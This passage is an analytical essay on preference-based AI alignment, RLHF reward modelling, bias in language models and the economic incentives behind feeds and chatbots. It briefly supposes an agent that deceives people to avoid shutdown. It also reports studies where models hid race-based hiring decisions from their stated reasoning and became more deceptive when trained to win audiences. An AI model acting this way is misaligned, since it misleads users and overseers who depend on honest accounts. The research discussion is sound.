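*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest criticism of the habit that Smart and colleagues measured. It calls this habit *preferentism* and divides it into four claims: that people act, more or less, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

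Their most basic objection is that a preference contains too little information. People construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, but mathematically a preference is only an ordering of two options. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers may value brevity, or may have noticed that the longer one was dishonest. A system that learns only the preference can't tell which, so it can't work out what the person would want in a new situation.

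A second objection is that some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A single score for each option can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Some evidence suggests that such cases are common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't account for.

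Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, the definition doesn't distinguish a system that respects people from one that makes their preferences easier to satisfy by changing them. Russell had the same worry about social media algorithms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the norms of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms. They accept that matching preferences works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will trade quality against cost.

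### The case for preferences

Stuart Russell defended preferences in a reply printed in Nathan Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*. He thinks critics misread the word "value", which in economics and AI roughly means utility, or how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". To avoid the confusion, he prefers to talk about preferences. He considers it a mistake to put values into a machine, because they are so hard to get right and errors could be catastrophic. He wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth, and to treat these predictions as uncertain.

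This proposal avoids several of the objections. It doesn't assume that everyone wants the same things, and "which life that person would prefer" is closer to Gabriel's informed preferences than to a record of clicks. Russell can therefore say that the man's beer purchases are only evidence of what he wants. Similarly, *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on the ethics of language models, treats preferences as evidence that bears on alignment but not as the final standard for it.

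Another argument for preferences is that the alternatives give someone else the power to decide. *Positive Alignment* (2026) favours AI that supports human flourishing, but concedes that this raises hard questions about when a system may resist a user's stated wishes and who has the standing to define flourishing. An assistant that refuses to order beer for a man to protect his health is paternalistic even if it is right that the beer would harm him. Asking people for their values doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a dataset of people's views about chatbots, and finds that truthfulness looks like a shared value, but people have different ideas about what makes something true.

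Russell's defence is weaker when people's preferences conflict. He suggests that a simple AI could maximise the sum of everyone's utility. Tasioulas objects that the preferences of a large enough crowd of bloodthirsty Romans could then outweigh the Christians' wish not to be fed to the lions. In response to a similar worry, Russell says that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious belief that requires killing them. Most people would agree, but a right that holds regardless of total utility is not a sum of preferences.

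The best case for preferences is that they provide information about what people want and a check on those who claim to know better. This becomes a problem when developers treat the information as the goal, as they usually do in RLHF.

### How ratings become one score

Developers use human ratings partly because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out, people are far better at recognising good behaviour than at writing down what it consists of. The model that predicts raters' choices in RLHF, known as the *reward model*, gives each answer a score, *r*. To turn the scores of two answers, A and B, into the chance that a rater picks A, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as the basis of the most common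 way to train a reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. As A's score rises above B's, the probability approaches 100%. As in pretraining, the penalty is −log *p*, but *p* is now the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A. The average penalty is then lowest when the formula gives 70%, which happens when e^(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 0.7/0.3. The gap between the scores is therefore ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

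Two different groups of raters could produce this number. In one, everyone thinks A is slightly better but picks B 30% of the time because they are tired or careless. In the other, 70% firmly want A and 30% firmly want B. The formula gives 0.85 in both cases. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard method assumes something like the first group and treats conflicting choices as noisy measurements of a single truth. This is sensible for an arithmetic problem, but for a question about how a chatbot should discuss religion, it means counting a minority's considered view as error.

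The next stage of training can make the minority's position worse. In the standard theory, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose the model originally gave A and B equally often. With β = 1, it gives A 70% of the time after training. With β = 5, it gives A nearly 99% of the time, so the 30% who wanted B almost never get it. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace split ratings with a majority vote before they fit the scores, which removes the minority from the data.

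Each choice also records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of every 100 students each gain 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20 each lose 20 units because they never learn how to pay for college. Together, the students gain 80 units and lose 400. But a reward model trained on their ratings scores leaving the grant out higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, even though no one in the example is prejudiced and the model has copied the ratings accurately.

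With more than two answers, the method amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count*, which here is the average chance that a rater would prefer an answer to one of the others. Halpern and colleagues note that this favours answers that few people strongly object to, and critics of the rule have long complained that it rewards blandness. Developers can keep more of the disagreement, for example by training reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this, and their models detected the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings in a real dataset.

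### Conduct and endorsed values

RLHF, then, copies one kind of actual conduct, the choices that raters make. Whether a system matches what people do is a separate question from whether it matches what they would stand by, which gives four possible combinations:

| | Matches endorsed values | Departs from endorsed values |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches actual conduct** | A spelling checker that makes the corrections careful writers make | A résumé screener trained on past hires; a feed trained on clicks |
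| **Departs from actual conduct** | A résumé screener that ignores a prejudice most managers share | An agent that deceives people to avoid shutdown |

An AI that reproduces people's biased conduct can depart from the values they endorse. Suppose that a firm's managers used to interview 20% of the men who applied and 10% of equally qualified women. A screening program trained to predict their decisions predicts most accurately if it gives the men a 20% chance of an interview and the women a 10% chance. If the managers would, on reflection, want equally qualified people to have an equal chance, the program matches their conduct perfectly but departs from their endorsed values by ten percentage points. Closing that gap makes the program worse at predicting what the managers did.

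A feed trained on clicks belongs in the same cell if people regret much of what they click on. But its match with conduct is less straightforward than the screener's, because a feed can change people's habits and so may have caused some of the conduct it matches.

The agent that deceives people to avoid shutdown is harder to place in the table. Its operators would not endorse the deception and presumably don't behave that way at work, so compared with them, it departs from both conduct and endorsed values. But plenty of people lie to save their jobs, and many fictional machines resist being switched off. Compared with everything people do and write, the agent may belong in the same cell as the screener. Anyone who uses the table therefore has to state whose conduct is the basis for comparison.

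The table's cells also don't match the division between AI ethics and AI safety exactly. Buolamwini and Gebru found that face-analysis programs made more mistakes on some groups of faces than on others. If people looking at the same photographs would make few of those mistakes, the programs were not copying human conduct, and their failure belongs in the same cell as the deceptive agent's. It is still a central example for the reflection view, because the unequal results came from people's choices about which faces to collect and which tests to run.

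People are most likely to argue over the cell for systems that depart from conduct but match endorsed values. *Justice After Identity* points out that critics might accuse a model of failing to represent human values if it resists a common prejudice. The accusation is correct if "human values" means actual conduct, but not if it means endorsed values. However, a developer could also describe its own opinions as what people would endorse on reflection, and evidence of what they would endorse is much harder to collect than clicks or ratings.

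## How closely do AI systems reproduce human bias?

If the reflection view is right, an AI system's biases should resemble those of the people whose words and decisions it learned from. Researchers can test this, but the result depends on what they compare the system with. A model can copy its training text perfectly and still misrepresent the world if the text is distorted. It can also exaggerate a pattern in the text, or treat people unequally in ways that no one would expect from the text or from past human decisions.

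### How bias gets into a model

Some bias comes from the choice of data. Suppose that half of a country's adults write 90% of its online text. In that half, 60% agree with some statement about women and work, while in the other half only 20% do. Among all adults, 40% agree, but a model that copies the text perfectly will agree 56% of the time (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%), because it reflects the people who wrote the text rather than the whole country. Real sources are also skewed. Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male, according to research cited in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025).

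Bias can also come from labels, the answers that people attach to training examples, such as "hired" or "better reply". *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes a reviewer who dislikes a dialect and consistently ranks replies written in it lower. A model trained on those rankings could learn the same bias. A label can also be a poor stand-in for what developers want to know, as when a health-care algorithm used patients' past costs to predict their medical needs. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't correct either problem.

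Ordinary language also carries bias in its word associations, even when no sentence states a prejudice. If writers mention one group mostly in stories about crime and another mostly in stories about business, a program that learns which words go together will associate the first group with crime and the second with business.

### The word-embedding association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found a way to measure these associations in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), which *Science* published in 2017. They used GloVe, a program that had processed a huge body of web text. GloVe gives each word an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends on which other words tend to appear near it. Researchers compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right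 angles.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is modelled on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant". It needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. Each target word *w* gets a score:

s(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

The effect size, *d*, compares the two target sets:

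*d* = (average s over *X* − average s over *Y*) / standard deviation of s over all the words in *X* and *Y*

In the flower and insect test, *X* is flower names, *Y* is insect names, *A* is pleasant words and *B* is unpleasant words. To use invented numbers, a flower name with an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones scores 0.10. If flowers score 0.10 on average, insects score −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then *d* is 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. Caliskan and colleagues found the same effect size, 1.50, in their actual test, where the maximum is about 2. Randomly shuffling the names between the two sets would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tries.

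The same method that found a harmless preference for flowers in GloVe also found that names typical of European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of African Americans. It found, too, that the gender associations of occupations tracked the real distribution of men and women across careers. GloVe absorbed the preference, the racial prejudice and the fact about the labour market in the same way, and its numbers don't distinguish between them.

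The effect size is easy to misread because it only measures the difference between two groups. In the test of age bias, the effect size was 1.21 in favour of young people's names over old people's names. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that both sets of names were closer in the embeddings to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The test also measures associations between words, so it can't show on its own how a program that uses the embeddings will treat an applicant or a patient.

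### Vallor's argument in *The AI Mirror*

Shannon Vallor's 2024 book generalizes this kind of finding to AI as a whole. According to Smith and Bakiner's (2025) review, she regards every technology as a mirror of human values but thinks AI amplifies those values in a way other technologies do not. A learning system finds patterns in records of what people have done and applies them to new cases. Vallor therefore calls AI "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past". Her account covers sentencing, insurance, hiring and medical diagnosis as much as chatbots.

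The records also cover some people far more than others. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, quotes Vallor's complaint that training data heavily over-represent English and young, white men in the Northern Hemisphere, partly because online platforms generate such data cheaply and in bulk. Her deeper worry is that users take the output for objective truth, when it reflects what some people thought worth recording.

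Vallor describes the threat from artificial general intelligence as "negligible" because machines have no lived experience. Without it, she argues, they have no mental model of what their data represent and no human concern for truth. She expects them to do badly at interpreting past events, weighing values that have no common scale, and reasoning that isn't straightforwardly deductive. She argues that talk of superhuman machines has taken over a conversation that should be about how human intelligence can grow alongside AI.

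She worries that people will stop practising judgement. Doctors may lose the habit of assessing each case individually, and citizens may lose the habit of deliberating together. Opaque systems can also give powerful people what she calls an "accountability shield". She describes the climate crisis as an "existential threat", and fears that AI will make it harder to imagine the new ways of living that people need to survive it.

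Hudson objects that language models reason cogently and can often justify what they say, which Vallor says machines can't do. His example, the 1960s program ELIZA, is weak support. Its replies made people feel understood, but a program can do that without being able to justify anything. AI systems' mathematical advances in 2026 are better evidence against Vallor's low estimate of machine reasoning, because finding a proof usually isn't straightforward, even though the finished proof is deductive.

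Hudson also doubts that the data problem is permanent. Developers want good data and have signed contracts with publishers such as *Time*, the *Financial Times* and *Le Monde*. That should improve accuracy, though archives from a few American and European publishers will do little to represent the people missing from the record. He adds that her portrayal of Silicon Valley's elite as villains obscures some complicated issues. Smith and Bakiner accept her view that machines are unlikely to replace human intelligence soon, but they note that the book offers little guidance on governing AI, and that some readers will wonder whether the mirror analogy can support all the claims she bases on it.

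Vallor's case against existential risk has a larger gap. Most defenders of the divergence view would agree that a machine needn't share human experience or concerns, and this is much of why they fear it. To show that the threat is negligible, she must also show that a system without lived experience can't become capable enough to do great damage, a claim that looks weaker as the systems improve. Her account of bias depends instead on how closely AI systems mirror human bias, which experiments can test.

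### Amplification

A model can be more biased than the data it learned from. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) describes a 2017 study by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, in which programs that identify objects and activities in pictures showed more gender bias than the pictures used to train them.

AI systems can exaggerate a bias by always choosing the most probable word. If a model gives "she" an 80% chance after "the nurse said that", such a system will print "she" every time, turning a split of 80 to 20 into 100 to 0 even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. Picking words at random in proportion to their probabilities would avoid this. RLHF can also exaggerate a majority preference, since training hard for high scores can make a model almost always give the answer that 70% of raters prefer.

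In a study published in *Nature*, Guilbeault and colleagues examined whether online images and text portray women as younger than men, a bias that can be checked against data on real ages. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but women consistently appeared younger in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, whose real ages are public, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in their pictures. Women in sales were older than men in every census year the team examined, but Google Images showed the reverse. The same bias appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly an occupation or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

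The team then had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each prompt gave an applicant's name, and the male and female names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, with 0.9 years less experience. When it later scored the résumés out of 100, it gave higher scores to older applicants. Each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or roughly one point over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men, so men weren't favoured at every age.

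Guilbeault and colleagues say ChatGPT amplifies the bias. That is true relative to the workforce, where the age gap is close to zero, but less clear relative to the model's training data. A gap of 1.6 years is smaller than the gaps in the celebrity pictures, and the study didn't measure the training text and the résumés on the same scale. The safest reading is that online media had already distorted the facts and ChatGPT reproduced the distortion.

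This bias can then spread to people. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for images of people in various occupations, picked one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Those who picked an image of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower than those who picked a man for the same occupation. Compared with a control group that searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars, participants who picked a woman guessed 1.75 years lower, and those who picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher. When people write based on such impressions, they add to the text that later models learn from.

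Models can also understate differences between groups. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of national cultures with measured values on six dimensions. The descriptions were similar to one another, fell near the middle of almost every scale, and differed markedly from the real countries. How closely models match real patterns also depends on the task. According to *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked directly but skew male when generating media in local languages.

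### Hiring tests that favour disadvantaged groups

Language models don't always reproduce employers' racial bias. In a 2003 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers matched résumés and found that applicants with white-sounding names got more replies than those with Black-sounding names. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that the language models they tested favored Black applicants over white ones.

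Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from information technology and changed only the details that signalled race or gender, mainly the name. Each model had to decide whether to interview the candidate, and each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the gaps in interview rates between groups were below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and the culture description from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

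Small changes to the instructions had unpredictable effects. When the researchers asked three leading models to reason before deciding, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, without mentioning either in its reasoning. Removing names isn't enough to prevent such bias, because models also favoured résumés that listed an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over otherwise identical résumés that listed one at Georgetown or Emory.

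To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the calculations inside the open models. They averaged a model's internal activity over text about Black people and over text about white people, and treated the difference as a direction representing race. They did the same for gender. During the hiring task, they shifted the activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This brought every gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This suggests that the models' internal representation of race and gender was driving the decisions.

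The study doesn't explain why the bias runs in this direction. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused it, but the gap was about as large without that language. Developers may have overcorrected for bias in post-training, or the instructions not to discriminate may have made the models overcorrect. The main tests all included such an instruction, so they don't show which way the models would lean without one. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions. A large study that Karvonen and Marks cite included them, along with job locations, and found gaps of only 1–2 points.

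These results are compatible with those of Guilbeault and colleagues. Karvonen and Marks kept the résumé the same and changed the candidate, whereas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write the résumés, and it gave women less experience. A model could favour a woman over a man with the same résumé and still give her less experience when it writes the résumé itself.

### A preference for machine-written text

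Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour text written by language models, a bias no employer could have had before such models existed. They collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by humans. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own versions. The same five models were shown pairs of human and AI texts and had to recommend one item from each pair, without being told who had written the texts. Each pair appeared in both orders, because many models tend to favour whichever option comes first.

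Machine-written text might simply be better, so the team also asked human raters to choose. The figures show how often each group preferred GPT-4's version:

| | Models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

The difference for products is large, but there were only 13 raters in all, and six for each type of text. Models and people chose GPT-3.5's film summaries about equally often, 56% and 57% of the time. Laurito and colleagues still see a risk of discrimination against people as a class. If businesses let models choose suppliers or screen applications, anyone who can't afford AI writing help would be at a disadvantage. The team calls the cost of that help a "gate tax".

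Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questions whether the models were responding to the author's identity, since nothing in the test stated it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the same data to check whether each model favored its own writing. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A difference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. This supports the narrower interpretation that the models share a preference for machine-written text but show no sign of favoring their own.

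Models may prefer machine-written text because it is familiar. Żatuchin cites research which found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it, and machine-written text is probably easy for them to predict. Laurito and colleagues also leave open the possibility that part of the effect is ordinary social bias against some of the human writers, because human writing contains signs of class, nationality and education that machine writing lacks.

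### Do models value some lives more than others?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported the most alarming result of this kind. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The team asked each question in both orders and fitted a score to every outcome:

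P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

Here μ is an outcome's average desirability, σ is how much it varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the normal distribution's formula for turning a gap into a probability. The equation serves much the same purpose as the Bradley–Terry formula in RLHF. It fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models', and the larger models rarely preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest, this happened in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop coherent systems of values and do more than repeat the biases in their training text.

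To compare lives, the team asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country, *U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *U* is the score and *N* is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give equal scores. By this measure, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives to GPT-4o. Lives in China ranked above those in the United States, and lives in Pakistan ranked above both. These rankings don't obviously copy prejudice in English-language text, which one might expect to favour Americans.

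A large exchange rate between lives in two countries can come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak one in a model that responds little to the number of lives. If the two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. With a gap of 0.5, the rate is about 1.6 if the slope is 1 and about 12 if the slope is 0.2.

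In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made the more basic criticism that the ranking is largely a product of how the question was asked. They asked GPT-4o similar questions but let it answer that it had no preference, and it chose that answer for every pair of the 11 countries. When they removed the neutral option, an uneven ranking came back.

Their other experiments give reasons to distrust such surveys in general. When they reordered the answer options or asked for a number instead of words, the models' answers often moved by more than the typical difference between countries. Asking a model to explain itself before it rated cover letters also changed which cultural values it appeared to favour. When they told models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers differed more from those of real people than different countries'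 answers differed from one another.

But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o would treat people equally. A biased manager would also choose "no preference" on a questionnaire, and Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps that the models never acknowledged. Mazeika and colleagues had already written that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright. A forced choice could reveal a real preference, or it could create one by making an indifferent system break a tie. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the ranking predicts what a model does in a practical task, such as allocating medical supplies. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-scoring option in over 60% of open-ended questions, but these were hypothetical questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Khan and colleagues caution that their experiments were limited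 and don't show that every test of this kind is invalid.

### Inherited, enlarged and new biases

The case that AI systems inherit human bias is strongest for word associations and for favouritism towards one's own group. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, studied how 77 models continued openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, favoured their own group and disparaged outsiders, as people tend to, but only some of the models with post-training did so. This pattern would be expected if the bias comes from human text and developers can partly train it away. Models also inherit the association between women and youth, but from online media rather than from the workforce.

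There is less evidence that models amplify the bias in their own training data. The image-labelling programs of 2017 are a clear case, and a model that always chooses the most likely answer must amplify bias. Many other reports of amplification compare a model with the world rather than with its training data, so they can't show whether the model exaggerated a bias or copied an exaggeration already in the data.

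The shared preference for machine-written text is the best candidate for a new bias, though a larger group of human raters would strengthen the evidence. The hiring gaps are new in a weaker sense. They reverse what employers did in the past, but if they come from developers' attempts to prevent discrimination, they still have a human source. It is too early to classify GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities, because nobody has shown that it affects anything outside forced-choice questions.

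The strict version of the reflection view, in which AI only reproduces what people put into the data, therefore fails. A looser version, in which AI also reflects developers' instructions and corrections, can still hold, but it no longer predicts which group the system will disadvantage. The new biases give little support to the divergence view either. A model that favors smoother prose or selects too many women for interviews is treating people unfairly, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it is pursuing a goal of its own.

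## Do AI systems reproduce the economy that builds them?

The reflection view blames more than skewed data. The DAIR group also objected to who builds AI and what they want from it. People who say that AI reproduces the economy behind it make several different claims, any of which could be true without the others. Some say that AI systems serve their owners' profit at the expense of their users. Others say that competition rewards harmful systems, whatever their owners intend. A few say that the fear of runaway AI is a disguised fear of capitalism, which would mean that supporters of the divergence view have misunderstood their own worry.

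### Whose wishes does a feed follow?

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Their ranking algorithms predict which posts each user will click on, share, reply to or linger over, and put those posts at the top. Researchers can also ask users what they want to see, so feeds are a good test of whether AI serves its owners or its users.

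Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The users rated all the posts in random order. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (about half the usual spread between posts), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers with a lower opinion of that side, and users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. People's taste for angry accounts can't explain the difference, because both sets of posts reflected whom they followed.

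In the autumn of 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values instead of about single posts. Their questionnaire, described in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), was based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. Posts from the accounts users followed reflected their values, but the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with those values.

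Replies seem to be a large part of the reason. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the algorithm apparently learned a lot from those replies. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers add that the posts X promoted were over four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans, probably because Democrats objected more to what they replied to. X has the same financial interest in both parties' attention, so the difference most likely comes from users' own conduct. The study was observational, so it can't prove any of this. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said X had recently changed it to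 favour friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

In a related experiment, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave 47 X users a slider for each of the 19 values and let them reorder their own feeds. The average correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In X's order, hedonism and stimulation were the strongest values, and values with a personal focus scored 4.14 on average, against 1.55 for those with a social focus. The correlation was low partly because the sliders were crude. Across the whole experiment, which had 250 participants, people could tell the feed they had designed from X's only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

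These audits show that feeds follow engagement when it conflicts with what users say they value, but not that profit requires this. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports reducing polarisation without sacrificing engagement, and X presumably didn't expect Bier's change to ruin engagement. People without a profit motive can also build a bad feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), two well-meaning participants who lacked background knowledge filled a feed with controversial, attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement algorithm would. So part of the problem is that clicks and replies are easy to count but hard to interpret.

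Giving users what they ask for would not be enough either. Milli and colleagues built a feed from the posts people said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already believed.

### Alignment as product development

Jessica Dai made a similar complaint about chatbots in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient. OpenAI and Anthropic presented alignment research as preparation for superintelligence, but Dai thought its leading methods were "almost exactly tailored to build better products". Those methods, used for ChatGPT and Claude at the time, were RLHF and a variant in which an AI does the rating. She compared them to the focus groups that marketers have used for decades.

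She thinks most of the companies' staff care about the research, and she doesn't accuse them of greed. But an organisation's objectives differ from those of the people in it, and a company that has to sell something will prefer some problems to others. Choosing values for a generally useful chatbot is easier than choosing values that would prevent a catastrophe, and averaging raters' opinions is easier than dealing with their disagreements.

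Dai also argues that these methods change how a model sounds more than what it has learned. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian female student whose name began with M. Both invented a shy, studious "Mei" who chafed at her parents' expectations. Two replies are weak evidence, but Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests are consistent with her argument. In those tests, models changed their decisions according to race or gender without mentioning either.

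Dai's argument is weaker where it moves from motive to result. A method that helps sell chatbots could also make them safer, just as good brakes help sell cars and also save lives. She grants that these methods may help with concrete harms, but it troubles her that the main lines of alignment research "just so happen" to suit the product. To support that suspicion, someone would have to find safety work that companies neglected because customers wouldn't pay for it. She also notes that many people who fear extinction dislike the companies' product focus as much as she does, so her criticism applies to an industry and not to the divergence view itself.

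### Training models to win customers and votes

A company with decent aims might lose to a rival that lies. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a language model to win over an audience makes it less honest. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which "Moloch" stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou used two open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, and three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. An audience of 20 simulated people, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, commented on the versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. In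 a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o to check the models' messages for deception and other harms, using 1,024 new items per task.

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

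These numbers are easy to misread. Nobody sold anything. "Sales" rose in the sense that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's about 56% of the time instead of 50%. The increases in deception are relative to low starting rates, so 14.0% more deceptive marketing means a rise from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The first two pairs also combine different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7% more deceptive, and the 22.3% belongs to a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points in the elections task. The text-feedback runs, with each gain beside its own harm, look like this:

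| Task | Model | Win rate above 50% | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six runs and less common in Llama's social media posts. Some were minor, such as a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material, or a post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold barely better, which fits poorly with the idea of a tradeoff between honesty and success. A control model trained on versions picked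 at random would show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices and how much from further training of any kind.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. Populist rhetoric and deceptive marketing still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). So the gain in persuasion carries over to humans, at least for sales.

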